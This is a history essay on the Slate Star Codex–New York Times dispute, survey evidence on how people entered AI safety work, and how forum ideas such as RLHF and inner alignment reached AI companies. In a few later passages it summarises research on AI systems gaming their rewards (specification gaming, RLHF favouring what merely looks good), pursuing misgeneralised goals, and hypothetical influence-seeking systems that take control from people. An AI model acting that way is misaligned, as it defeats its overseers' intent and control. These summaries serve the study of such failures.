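Alexander deleted the blog on the evening of Monday 22 June 2020. The Washington Free Beacon reported that week that he did it on Monday evening, and The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* put it late on Monday. DeMarco (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Cancels*, wrote on 23 June that the blog had come down the day before. Some accounts, including AllSides' *When 'Boundary Policing' Becomes Intimidation* (2020), give the date as 23 June, probably because most people heard about it that day.

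Alexander replaced the blog's 1,557 posts with a single note. He reasoned that without a blog there would be no story, or the story would have to address how the *Times* treated bloggers. About 513,000 people read the note, on a site that normally had around 20,000 visits a day. So many readers cancelled their subscriptions to the newspaper that, by his account, its customer service staff began asking callers whether it was "about that blog thing".

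Ben Pace of the LessWrong team and Rob Bensinger of MIRI put together a petition asking the *Times* not to reveal the name. Alexander counted 7,500 signatures and Aaronson about 8,000. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt signed it.

Alexander had also asked readers to write politely to Metz's editor, whom he named, though he left Metz's name out of the note. He had assumed that an editor at a large newspaper would have staff to sort her mail. In *Still Alive*, his first post on the new site, he admitted that his request had sent hundreds or thousands of emails to one person's work inbox, and apologised. He also apologised for giving the *Times* only about a day's warning before he deleted the blog, which must have looked like a bizarre ultimatum.

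Metz wrote that he and his editor received a great deal of online abuse, and that readers of the blog shared his address and phone number on Twitter. Meanwhile, people who disliked Alexander posted his surname wherever they could.

### Should the newspaper have printed his name?

Alexander wanted to withhold his full name mainly because of his patients. Psychiatrists learn to reveal little about themselves, so that patients can project their own conflicts onto them. One of his teachers had stopped keeping personal items in his office after a patient asked whether the children in a photograph were his. Alexander had published his opinions on almost everything, including psychiatry, and thought patients who read them could not have a normal relationship with him.

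He had also faced this problem before. In the early 2010s he blogged under his full name, and an interviewer for the job he most wanted asked whether having a blog made him unprofessional. He didn't get that job or any other that year, and nearly gave up medicine. He then deleted the blog, started a new one under a pseudonym and found a job the following year.

In his June 2020 note, Alexander put more weight on danger. He had received death threats, and people had made harassing calls to his workplace. He feared that someone might send armed police to his house with a false emergency call, as had happened to some of his readers. Seven months later, he was more candid in *Still Alive*. He wrote that he had a phobia of exposure, that the threats frightened him about as much as they would anyone, and that anonymity made him feel safe but probably wasn't needed to keep him alive. He felt bad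 about having recruited people to a crusade "on false pretenses".

Alexander's argument about patients holds up better. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* points out that counsellors already consider it unethical to have a second relationship with a client outside the consulting room. A devoted reader of a psychiatrist's blog has something like a relationship with the psychiatrist, even if they have never met. Aaronson was less sure. He wondered whether it would be so terrible for one psychiatrist to have a public personality, which some patients might even seek out, but he still thought the choice was Alexander's.

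The newspaper declined to discuss an unpublished article. Its spokeswoman said that when it reported on "newsworthy or influential figures", it aimed to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it could. Its standards editor, Philip Corbett, discussed the general problem in The Desk (2020), describing how the paper balances fairness and privacy against its chief goal of telling readers what it knows. Several journalists wrote to Alexander that reporting often means revealing what people would rather hide. They compared him to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whom reporters had spent years trying to name. Alexander replied that people rarely set out to become influential, so a rule that removes their privacy when that happens protects nobody.

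The *Times* had followed no obvious consistent rule on naming people before. In February 2020 it profiled a left-wing podcast and called one of the hosts Virgil Texas, which it said was a pseudonym. In 2017 it quoted a baseball analyst known only as Tom Tango, and in 2015 it granted anonymity to a source because she had "always wanted to be an anonymous source". A Slate Star Codex commenter who posted as "bean" said that Metz had readily agreed to use his pseudonym. Readers can reasonably expect to learn more about an article's subject than about its sources, but the podcaster was also a subject, and the paper never explained why Alexander's case was different.

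The staff didn't agree about the rule either. Four *Times* journalists wrote to Alexander to offer sympathy, and each explained the rule differently. The Daily Beast reported an argument on an internal message board with more than 2,000 members. Technology and product staff asked why the newspaper was "doxxing" a blogger, and others answered that the word means exposing someone to encourage harassment, which was not the paper's aim. 200 Proof Liberals (2020), a blog that also had doubts about the word, argued that editors shouldn't give the people they write about a veto, but should weigh the harm in each case instead of citing a policy. This seems the best short answer to the general question, although it leaves Alexander's case to the editors' judgement.

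Metz's strongest point was that Alexander's surname was already easy to find. He later said it had taken him less than five minutes, and Aaronson agreed that it wasn't hard. One of Aaronson's readers said he had done it in under a minute. But these searches started from the blog, and Alexander was worried about patients, who would know him as Dr Siskind and look up that name. According to Alexander, such a search would not immediately lead to the blog, and he had left some of his old writing online so that people would find that instead. Readers who tested this got different results. An article in the *Times* would have come near the top of any search for his name, so printing it would have made the blog easier for patients to find.

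### From deletion to return

On 9 July 2020, *The New Yorker* published *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had until recently written for the *Times*'s magazine. He thought it was ludicrous to think the newspaper would send a reporter to destroy a niche blogger. In his account, rationalists had seen a sinister pattern in a series of accidents despite their interest in cognitive bias, and technology investors such as Balaji Srinivasan and Paul Graham had made Alexander a mascot for their fight with the press. The article was critical, but many rationalists accepted it as fair. The Scholar's Stage took this as evidence that they didn't object to all criticism, and that Lewis-Kraus had understood them better than Metz later did.

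By 22 July the old posts were back online with comments turned off, according to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Slate Star Codex*. While restoring them, Alexander accidentally sent about 300 emails to each of 5,000 people. He wrote almost nothing new for the rest of the year.

On 21 January 2021, Scott Alexander started Astral Codex Ten on the newsletter platform Substack and gave his full name in the first post. He had taken advice on his safety and left the clinic where he worked, partly because people had been calling it to try to get him fired. He was also starting a small practice, Lorien Psychiatry, to offer cheap care to people without insurance.

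By then he no longer thought politics had much to do with the dispute. His best guess was that the *Times* had a guideline about real names, that some editors followed it more strictly than others, and that he had been unlucky to get a strict one. He said the newspaper had done the right thing by dropping the article, so he no longer had a complaint against it.

### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

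The *Times* published Metz's article on 13 February 2021. Metz described Slate Star Codex as the centre of a community that tried to "re-examine the world through cold and careful thought", and as a window into the mind of Silicon Valley. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him it was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Metz also named Graham and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, among its admirers and readers, and reported that the investor Marc Andreessen followed it on Twitter.

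Metz wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of DeepMind, shared the rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and therefore felt they were among the only people prepared to build it safely. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". Aaronson complained that Metz had made a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister, and had not mentioned that established experts such as Stuart Russell credited Yudkowsky with a central part in starting the field.

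Most of the anger was about other passages. Metz wrote that white supremacists and neo-fascists were among the voices in the blog's comments. He noted that the blog had linked to Nick Land, a British philosopher associated with neoreaction, a far-right movement that rejects democracy. He also wrote that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with" Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, which proposed a link between race and IQ. In another post, according to Metz, Alexander had pointed out that Murray believed Black people were genetically less intelligent than white people.

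He also reported an email in which Srinivasan discussed using neoreactionaries against a hostile journalist. Boing Boing covered the email under the headline *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021). Srinivasan was among those who wrote to Alexander in 2020 to offer support and, as Alexander joked, some very creative suggestions for dealing with reporters.

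### Was the article fair?

Alexander replied within a day in *Statement on New York Times Article*, explaining that the post in which he agreed with Murray was about poverty, not race. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old truck driver could be taught to program, and both favoured a guaranteed basic income. Metz's two sentences were true, but anyone reading them together would think Alexander had endorsed Murray's views on race in that post. This was the article's worst passage, and even some of Alexander's critics might have trouble defending it.

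Alexander answered three other charges. Metz had written that Alexander compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander said he had meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that he had long since crossed out the line. He thought there were few women in technology mainly because girls lost interest by high school at the latest, and he denied that they were any worse at mathematics. In response to the claim that he had links to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel, he said he had exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party, had written a 30,000-word attack on another of the people Metz named, and had voted for Joe Biden.

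Aaronson found no false statements in the article, only insinuation. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* found at least one mistake. Metz had described a memo by James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in 2017, as attributing the shortage of women in technical jobs solely to biology. Damore had written that biological differences "may in part explain" the shortage.

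The defence of the link to Land is weaker. Both Aaronson and Reason say that Land was then known mainly for his writing on AI and philosophy and had not yet become a neoreactionary. But Land's best-known neoreactionary essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*, appeared in 2012, the year before Slate Star Codex began.

The economist Noah Smith questioned whether Slate Star Codex mattered as much as Metz suggested. In Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, he took the roughly 8,000 people who answered the Slate Star Codex survey in 2020 and assumed the blog had four times as many regular readers. Even if all 32,000 worked in technology around San Francisco, they would be only about 8 per cent of the area's 387,000 tech workers. About 40 per cent of those surveyed worked in computing, so a better upper limit is 3 per cent. These figures are good evidence that the blog didn't represent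 Silicon Valley, but they don't rule out influence through a few powerful readers. Smith accepted that Altman and Graham were big fans.

Alexander believed that the *Times* had misrepresented him in retaliation for embarrassing it. He offered no direct evidence beyond warnings from people he described as "in the know". He had earlier heard that after he deleted the blog, Metz switched from interviewing friendly sources to interviewing people who hated him. But journalists told him there could be innocent reasons for this, such as Metz wondering what Alexander had to hide.

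The Scholar's Stage gives a less dramatic explanation: reporters need a frame to fit a whole community into a few thousand words, and Metz chose one that fit badly. It quotes a former *Times* editor who said reporters there often looked for stories that matched a narrative their editors had already chosen. He wasn't describing this article, so his account shows only how it might have come about.

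Other writers defended Metz. The journalist Elizabeth Spiers argued that only a tiny, insular community could imagine the *Times* was out to get Alexander, because hardly anyone at the paper had heard of him. Another defender, who had known the community since its early days, thought the article was not very illuminating or very objectionable. He pointed out that Metz had set out to write an ordinary story and met a wave of hostility, so it would be natural for him to ask what kind of community reacts like that. Boing Boing took a middle position. It considered the links between technology investors and the far right a serious subject, but called the article "a mess" for putting Slate Star Codex at the centre of them.

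### The email

Later in 2021, an acquaintance of Alexander's published an email that he said Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014. He published it because he thought Alexander was being dishonest about his relationship with neoreaction. As of 2024, Alexander had not publicly denied writing the email, and he declined to comment when a critic asked him about it.

segyges, in *The Scott Alexander Email*, reproduces much of the text with a hostile commentary. The email is a list of reasons why reading neoreactionaries was not a waste of time. The first is that "HBD", or human biodiversity, was "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". Human biodiversity is a recent name for race science, which claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. The writer asked the recipient never to tell anyone he had said this. He also thought that neoreactionaries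 were almost the only people discussing such questions, and that accusations of racism and sexism were a club used to beat groups such as rationalists and Silicon Valley programmers.

segyges follows the two links given in support of that first claim, finds that both deal with the IQ scores of Black and white Americans, and concludes that the writer can only have meant that Black Americans are probably less intelligent for genetic reasons. This goes a little too far, since the wording is hedged and a link doesn't endorse everything on the page. Alexander had also published a long and well-known rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013. But if the email is genuine, he privately took these claims about race more seriously than he let his readers know. His reply to the *Times* was right about the post Metz cited, but it left readers with an incomplete picture of his views.

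The email is about one man, and people still dispute how close the wider community was to neoreaction. *Reliable Sources*, an essay about the Wikipedia editor David Gerard, describes rationalists and neoreactionaries as separate groups that mostly disliked each other. It argues that Gerard tried to link the two in people's minds, partly by using one passing sentence in a TechCrunch article. A reader who admired the essay replied that it understated the link. Smith considered Alexander fairly conservative and thought he should have banned Nazis from his comments long before, but had seen no sign that their ideas had taken root among rationalists.

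### Metz's answer in 2024

On 16 March 2024 Metz discussed the article with one of its critics, ZMD, who called the Murray passage a sleazy attempt at guilt by association (*My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD 2024). Metz answered that what he wrote was true, that readers could interpret it in different ways, and that Alexander and his community often danced around the subject of race, "whether it's in print or not in print". The email gives this some support, but it doesn't justify using a post about poverty as the evidence.

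They also disagreed about Kelsey Piper. Metz had written that she thought discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair, and that she wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told ZMD that she and Metz had been discussing whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism. She had suggested that he check the blog's own survey data, or traffic to right-wing sites, instead of quoting one person on each side. Metz said he had gone over everything with her before publication and she had objected only afterwards. Her suggestion was a good one. Aaronson said that Alexander had talked some readers out of voting for Donald Trump, but neither he nor Metz's critics produced numbers to settle the question.

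When asked what public interest there was in the surname, Metz replied that Alexander was influential. He said that once someone is worth writing about, a newspaper should leave out facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. Metz considered professional ethics Alexander's problem, since Alexander had chosen to be both a psychiatrist and a popular blogger. This explains why the *Times* wrote about him, but not what readers would have gained from the surname in 2020, when nearly everyone who knew his work knew him as Scott Alexander. Metz did say he had come to understand how much privacy mattered to the community, but "had to go through that whole experience to completely get it".

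### What it did to the discussion of AI

The dispute brought the blog attention. More than sixty times as many people read the deletion note as had answered that year's survey, and Alexander wrote in February 2021 that he was making a lot of money on Substack. Some of the newcomers presumably went on to read about AI, but nobody has counted them, and the note they came to read was about privacy. The forums continued without Alexander, but the blog had no new writing for seven months just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, when an author who could explain language models to ordinary readers would have been especially useful.

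Some evidence suggests that the dispute tied AI risk to political controversy. Metz wrote about the rationalists' fears about AI in the same article as race and neoreaction, and people who share those fears have had to answer for the connection since. In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad published a long critique of Alexander's writing on race, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, most of whom already knew the community, argued about it. No survey or study shows that the article made the public or AI researchers less willing to take AI risk seriously.

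AI was a minor part of the dispute. Most people who wrote about the dispute were interested in privacy, race or the state of journalism. Even Smith, who defended the rationalists against Metz, described them as mainly occupied with "navel-gazing about Bayes' Rule, utilitarianism, and robots". He evidently didn't think their views on AI were sinister or important.

The best-supported effect of the dispute is greater distrust of the press. In 2020 several people in technology began a campaign to refuse interviews to the *Times*, although it is unclear how many joined or how long they kept it up. Aaronson wrote on the day the article appeared that he would continue talking to journalists, including Metz. He returned to the question in a new post two days later (Aaronson, 2021), and his readers' arguments changed his mind about Metz.

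This distrust later affected reporting on AI. On 12 February 2024, ZMD met Metz at a protest by Pause AI, a group that wants to stop developers from building more powerful systems. ZMD told him that people in rationalist circles advised against talking to journalists. When the interview came out, one commenter warned that such conversations would only teach Metz how to attack the AI safety movement more effectively.

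Some of this distrust was older, since readers had feared a hostile article before anyone mentioned Alexander's surname. It also did not always extend to other journalists. Some of ZMD's friends thought it made sense to talk to journalists other than Metz, and ZMD and others considered *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a 2024 *New Yorker* article by Andrew Marantz, much fairer than Metz's.

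## Did reading the forums lead people into AI safety work?

Some people went into AI safety because of what they read on LessWrong. But people who work on AI risk and similar problems give organisations and people they met more credit for leading them there than anything they read. The best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, which funded both MIRI and CFAR and wanted to know what was bringing people into the work.

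### Open Philanthropy's survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy sent a questionnaire to 242 people, and 217 filled it in. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes most of them as involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. Some worked on AI risk, but others worked on preventing pandemics or recruiting for effective altruism, so the results are not about AI safety alone.

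Rose and a colleague, Claire Zabel, relied on advisers in each field to suggest whom to invite. As a rough test, they told advisers that a person was worth inviting if the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation if it would keep that person from being barred from the field forever. Open Philanthropy expected that this method missed many good people. Some advisers also worked at organisations that respondents would be rating, which may have raised those organisations' scores.

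The questionnaire took most people about three hours. Respondents first listed the things since the age of 11 that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar background and ability, and picked the four most important. Then, for the first time, they saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism or the rationalist community. They rated each of these "influences" and named the three that had helped them most.

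Open Philanthropy used the answers to calculate four measures for each influence. Two were the share of people who mentioned it without prompting and its share of everyone's top-four lists. The other two, based on the list of 34, were its share of the top-three choices and its share of what Rose called impact points.

An influence earned 1 point from each person who said it had "slightly helped" them, 3 points for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot". The matching "hindered" answers subtracted the same number of points. If someone chose more than one answer, Rose used the average.

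| Respondent | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | helped a lot | 10 |
| Ben | slightly helped | 1 |
| Carla | slightly hindered, and also helped | (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 |

The blog gets 12 points. If all the influences together got 400, its share is 12/400, or 3 per cent. Ten of the 12 points come from Ana, so the blog's score depends heavily on the decision to make "helped a lot" worth 10. If that answer were worth 5, the blog would have 7 points.

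Rose also calculated a version of each measure that gave more weight to respondents whose careers would do more good, as guessed by a small group of advisers. If they thought Ben's career would do ten times as much good as Ana's or Carla's, the blog would have 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 points, and the total would change too. OpenAI did much better in this version because its employees tended to get high weights and to say that their employer had helped them. Rose wrote that ranking careers in this way "felt weird and risky to do", and kept the individual weights private.

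### What people credited

Seven influences did well on most of the measures. They were 80,000 Hours (which gives career advice), the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong was in a second group with CFAR and OpenAI, whose scores depended more on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. No influence got more than 10 per cent of the impact points.

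Open Philanthropy asked respondents to count Yudkowsky's writings separately from LessWrong. He had finished his founding essays by 2009, so the site's most reliable influence probably came from writing much older than the arguments about takeoff and inner alignment. The split is partly artificial, though, since most people would have found the essays on LessWrong.

Open Philanthropy also compared kinds of influence. The figures in the second column come only from the top-four lists, where people could also name friends and colleagues.

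| Kind of influence | Share of credit among the 34 influences | Share when particular people are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Books, blog posts and other works | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Discussion platforms and groups | 10–20% | about 10% |
| Direct contact with particular people | not included | about 30% |

The third category combined forums with local and university groups. Those groups were among the seven strongest influences, so forums themselves received little of the credit. But these figures understate how much people read. 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation, although many people first came across it as a website. Somebody who read an essay, wrote to its author and later worked with them could reasonably credit the essay, the author or the employer.

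The answers also depended on whether respondents were given a list of influences. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when it was on a list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of influences themselves. Rose suspected that people asked whether an organisation had helped them sometimes answered whether they liked it. But the unprompted answers were so varied that a few mentions could move an influence far up the ranking. CFAR was in the top five of the unweighted ranking, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents had listed it.

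Ten of the 34 influences were rationalist or close to it. Respondents were more likely to dislike these than the others, and to say these had hindered them, though some rationalist organisations and writings were well liked. The negative answers lowered the overall scores only slightly, because they made up less than a tenth of the points for almost every influence.

But the survey can't show how many people the rationalists drove away. Anyone they put off entirely probably wouldn't have gone into the work, so wouldn't have been invited to respond. If LessWrong repelled ten promising people for every one it attracted, Open Philanthropy would have heard mostly from those it attracted. Rose acknowledged this, describing the results as mainly data about success stories.

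Rose thought most of the influence people reported had happened between 2015 and 2018. The rebuilt LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were still new at the end of that period, so the survey captured little of their influence.

### Where they first met the ideas

Respondents also described how they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, including rationality and Bostrom's work on human extinction. About a quarter learned through somebody they knew, and 4 per cent through a class at school or university, which was more than through either Slate Star Codex or Bostrom's work. According to Open Philanthropy, LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* were more common starting points for these respondents than for effective altruists in general.

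When a friend casually recommended the Harry Potter story and the reader went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the story rather than the friend. He reasoned that almost anyone could have recommended the story, but nothing else could have replaced it. That seems sensible, but it is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and it makes reading look more important. Another person had played some part in 36 per cent of the introductions.

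The median respondent first encountered the community's ideas at age 20, in about 2015. The forum discussions of 2016–2021 therefore could not have introduced roughly half of the respondents to those ideas, but may have strengthened their interest in AI risk or changed their views on it.

### LessWrong's falling share

Surveys of the whole effective altruism movement cover more people and more years, but they are less direct evidence because someone can join the movement and never work on AI. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 self-described members. LessWrong had introduced 255 of them (31 per cent) to the movement, more than twice as many as friends had. It was also the most common answer when they were asked what had got them more involved. Only 332 supported work on AI risk, compared with 579 who supported work on poverty.

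The 31 per cent is probably too high. The survey's organisers, .impact and Charity Science, advertised it on LessWrong but not on the websites of 80,000 Hours or the movement's main charities, and more respondents came from LessWrong than from any other source. When the organisers announced the results, Gregory Lewis, a member of the movement, compared their method to surveying Oxford's Christians by asking priests to spread the word. If only the Catholic priest were keen to help, the survey would find that Oxford's Christians were overwhelmingly Catholic.

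Lewis accepted that the survey could still provide minimum numbers. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours thought there were between one and two thousand effective altruists worldwide at the time. If he was right, the 255 people LessWrong had introduced to the movement made up at least an eighth of it, regardless of how the survey's organisers had found them.

LessWrong's share then fell to 9.6 per cent in 2019, according to Moss in *EA Survey 2019*. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports a further drop of between 1.4 and 1.9 points, to about 8 per cent, half the share who had first heard of the movement from someone they knew. The site's decline must explain part of the fall. *EA Survey 2017 Series* describes LessWrong as a "wellspring" of new members for several years until its community faded.

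But LessWrong's share could have fallen even if it recruited as many people as before, because 80,000 Hours and podcasts were bringing in more newcomers. The sampling problem may also have reversed, since in one later survey fewer than 1 per cent of respondents arrived through a link on LessWrong. Sleegers and Moss found the same downward trend in *EA Survey 2022*, and readers argued about the cause. One blamed the large sums Open Philanthropy had spent on other ways of recruiting people. Another suggested that every site does best in its early years, when it reaches the people who are easiest to persuade.

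LessWrong remained more important to people who cared about AI. In one of the surveys after 2014, 12 per cent of all respondents said the site had introduced them to effective altruism, compared with 26 per cent of those who supported work on AI or the long-term future. This fits Open Philanthropy's finding that LessWrong was a more common starting point among the people it had picked. Neither result shows that the site made anyone care about AI, because people already interested in AI had more reason to visit.

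*A Taxonomy of EA Origin Stories*, a post that used the 2014 answers, makes a similar point about effective altruism. Its author thought that anyone who finds LessWrong probably shares much of its outlook already. Many members had reached the movement's conclusions by themselves, often from utilitarian philosophy, and then looked for others who agreed. Such people might gain colleagues and a vocabulary from a forum more than a new belief. A forum could still lead them to a career in AI safety by making them aware of the field.

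LessWrong also surveyed its own readers. Hurford and colleagues counted 468 effective altruists in the 2013 survey, or 29 per cent of respondents. The 2016 survey included more, but their share had fallen to 22 per cent. The site was therefore reaching several hundred people who might have considered working on AI risk, at a time when few people did. But these figures don't show whether they became readers or effective altruists first.

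There was no comparable survey at the end of the period. *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) reported an unofficial survey that drew only 61 responses, while more than 8,000 people answered the Slate Star Codex survey that year. A LessWrong developer replied that the team had planned a fuller survey for about April, but that the pandemic had changed its priorities.

### From readers to recruits

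An interested reader still needed a way into a very small field. In 2018 MIRI and CFAR began running the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops. MIRI (2018) described them as invitation-only events for possible future employees with strong engineering backgrounds. One participant had already joined MIRI's staff.

The workshops lasted four or five days and took place in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. About half the teaching was on how to reason and half was on alignment, including approaches other than MIRI's. Participants could also talk to the staff during long breaks, walks and evening discussions. In *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI promised to pay for everything, including travel from anywhere in the world.

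Not everyone who came was a LessWrong reader. MIRI especially sought recruits among functional programmers, who build software out of something close to mathematical functions, because it thought their way of thinking suited the problem. It also sought them among the community's readers, and one of its recruiters led a group along the US East Coast to visit Slate Star Codex meetups.

Edward Kmett was well known for his work in Haskell, a functional programming language, and had read LessWrong for a long time without commenting. After he joined MIRI in 2018, he attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with other programmers. Counts of posts and comments leave out readers like him.

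By the end of 2019, 12 people who had attended an AIRCS workshop had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research. CFAR (2019) believed the workshop had made a real difference in nine of those cases. MIRI had hired six attendees, and others had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, a small research nonprofit. Three of the 12 had since left and were no longer working on alignment.

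CFAR also produced the closest thing to a survey of how alignment researchers entered the field. It counted 66 technical researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Thirty-eight of them had attended some kind of workshop, and workshops seemed to have played a part in the careers of at least 15.

The 38 researchers who had spent several days at one of the rationalist community's events made up more than half of the field, so the two were closely tied. The 15 is better evidence of recruitment, but it is less certain. CFAR admitted that neither its staff nor the participants could really tell what would have happened without a workshop. It also had a reason to be generous, because it published these figures in a post asking for donations. And it counted workshops rather than reading, so someone who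 went into alignment because of the Sequences but never attended a workshop would be among the other 28.

MIRI also turned away some workshop participants. Arthur, a programmer from France, passed a paid two-day trial and flew to California to attend a workshop while MIRI considered him for an internship. In *AIRCS Workshop*, he recalls feeling awkward when asked to speak openly about his feelings in a group exercise while people who might hire him watched. A few days later, MIRI told him it would not take his application further for now.

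The recruiter replied that Arthur was very capable but knew less about AI safety than most candidates. He had suspected before the workshop that this would rule Arthur out, but had thought it worth the gamble. Anna Salamon, whose post had started LessWrong's revival, added that the workshops were only partly meant to recruit for MIRI, and that she hoped people would go on to many kinds of AI safety work. Both agreed that combining a course with a job interview was awkward. Reading more about alignment beforehand might have helped a candidate like Arthur a good deal, which is one practical way the forums could lead to a job.

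MIRI and CFAR ran a longer course, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, for people who wanted to try research. In 2019, 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers attended for 14 days. CFAR's *August Newsletter* reports that they attempted research of their own, heard Paul Christiano talk about his, and practised blogging to develop their ideas. They published some of the results on LessWrong. The forum was therefore a place where new researchers learned to work as well as a way into the field. So some people who seem to have come from the forum may have started posting only after deciding on a career.

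Much of this depended on money. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI over two years, for work that included the workshops and the summer programme. It separately recommended $150,000 to pay programmers who wanted to leave their jobs and spend three to six months moving into AI safety. A reader convinced by the arguments in 2012 would have had far fewer ways to act on them. This may be why respondents gave organisations so much of the credit in 2020, though Open Philanthropy was asking them about work it had helped to pay for.

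MIRI (2019) reported that its research team had grown by eight people in two years, and that new staff typically came through AIRCS workshops. MIRI had held eight of these workshops that year and planned ten for 2020, but the pandemic stopped them after the first few months. CFAR had told donors that its work benefited MIRI more than other groups, so the value of the workshops depended partly on the value of MIRI's research. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost faith in much of that research.

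## How did the ideas reach AI companies?

Few of the workshop recruits went to AI companies. The forums' ideas mostly arrived there with researchers who were already writing about them. From 2018, Rohin Shah also sent out a weekly email summarising new work. Some of the companies' founders had read about AI risk too, but mostly in writing that predated the rebuilt LessWrong.

### Forum writers on the payroll

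Paul Christiano is the clearest case. According to AXRP, he joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. While working there, he wrote his posts on takeoff and on how people might lose control of AI. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind, and Shah, who later worked there, were among those who commented on *What failure looks like* in March 2019. Staff of rival companies could argue in public about the purpose of their work, which companies don't usually encourage.

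Christiano also wrote the third of the sequences the Alignment Forum opened with. It describes iterated amplification, a method meant for questions too hard for a person to judge alone. The person splits the question into easier parts and gives each to a copy of an AI assistant. A new assistant then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person can use copies of it on even harder questions. In October 2018, the month the forum opened, OpenAI published a test of the method on small artificial problems.

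Paul Christiano's most widely used work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits him with leading its invention at OpenAI. In RLHF, a person looks at two examples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network learns to predict these choices, and the system is rewarded for behaviour that the network predicts people will like. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without having to write a formula for a good one.

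This partly addressed the problem that had worried the community in 2016, which was that nobody could write down what people want. But the method owed a good deal to ordinary machine learning, where researchers had already trained systems on people's judgements. It also has the weakness Christiano described in his forum posts, since it rewards whatever looks good to the person choosing.

At DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna collected examples of systems that found unintended ways to score well, such as a boat in a racing game that circled endlessly to hit the same targets. She published the list on her own blog as *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018). In a later post on DeepMind's blog, she and her colleagues explained the problem for machine-learning researchers. In this case, the work went from the company to the forums. Krakovna copied the post there after another user suggested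 that people would want to link to it.

The idea of inner alignment went the other way, from the online communities to an AI company. Shah had moved to DeepMind by 2021. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) described "goal misgeneralisation", as when the maze agent learns to seek red things instead of doors. In one of DeepMind's examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide anyway and kept losing points.

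Evan Hubinger and his colleagues had described the same problem on the Alignment Forum in 2019. DeepMind's version drops most of their vocabulary and doesn't require the network to contain an optimiser, the part critics found hardest to define. It is probably the best example of a company's researchers taking up and testing a forum idea.

None of this shows that the forums changed what the companies built or how fast they built it. Christiano and Shah worked on small safety teams, and the companies may have hired them mainly because they were good at machine learning.

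### The Alignment Newsletter

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the first issue of his newsletter on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. He wanted to tell researchers about work outside their own specialities, which was hard to follow because it was spread over blogs, forums and conference papers.

Shah wrote a summary of each item, limited to what he thought its authors would agree with, and usually added a separate opinion of his own. He opened with highlights, the items that most alignment researchers ought to read. Every summary also went into a public spreadsheet so that readers could look up unfamiliar papers. Shah used it himself a couple of times a week.

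The newsletter covered an unusual mix of material. One issue from 2021 included two of Christiano's forum posts, a robotics paper and a study of how much computation it takes to play the board game Hex. Another summarised Christiano's post *What failure looks like* and a podcast with three members of OpenAI's policy staff. *What failure looks like* tells two stories. In the first, people slowly lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals. Shah thought people would probably avoid this, because AI would improve human reasoning as paper and the internet had. The second is about systems that seek influence, which he considered the most likely way for a failure of technical safety work to end in catastrophe.

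By April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers, according to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). The largest jump after the launch was 112 subscribers in one week, after Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, recommended it on Twitter. A mention on Slate Star Codex and a place on LessWrong's curated list together brought 29 more the following week.

Shah didn't know who most of the subscribers were. Even if nearly everyone in AI safety research and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of them. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. The largest group was six researchers who had shown no obvious public interest in human extinction. If the sample was typical, the list included between about 100 and 400 such researchers. That suggests the newsletter reached beyond the community, though a sample of 25 gives only a very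 rough estimate, and Shah couldn't tell why these researchers had subscribed.

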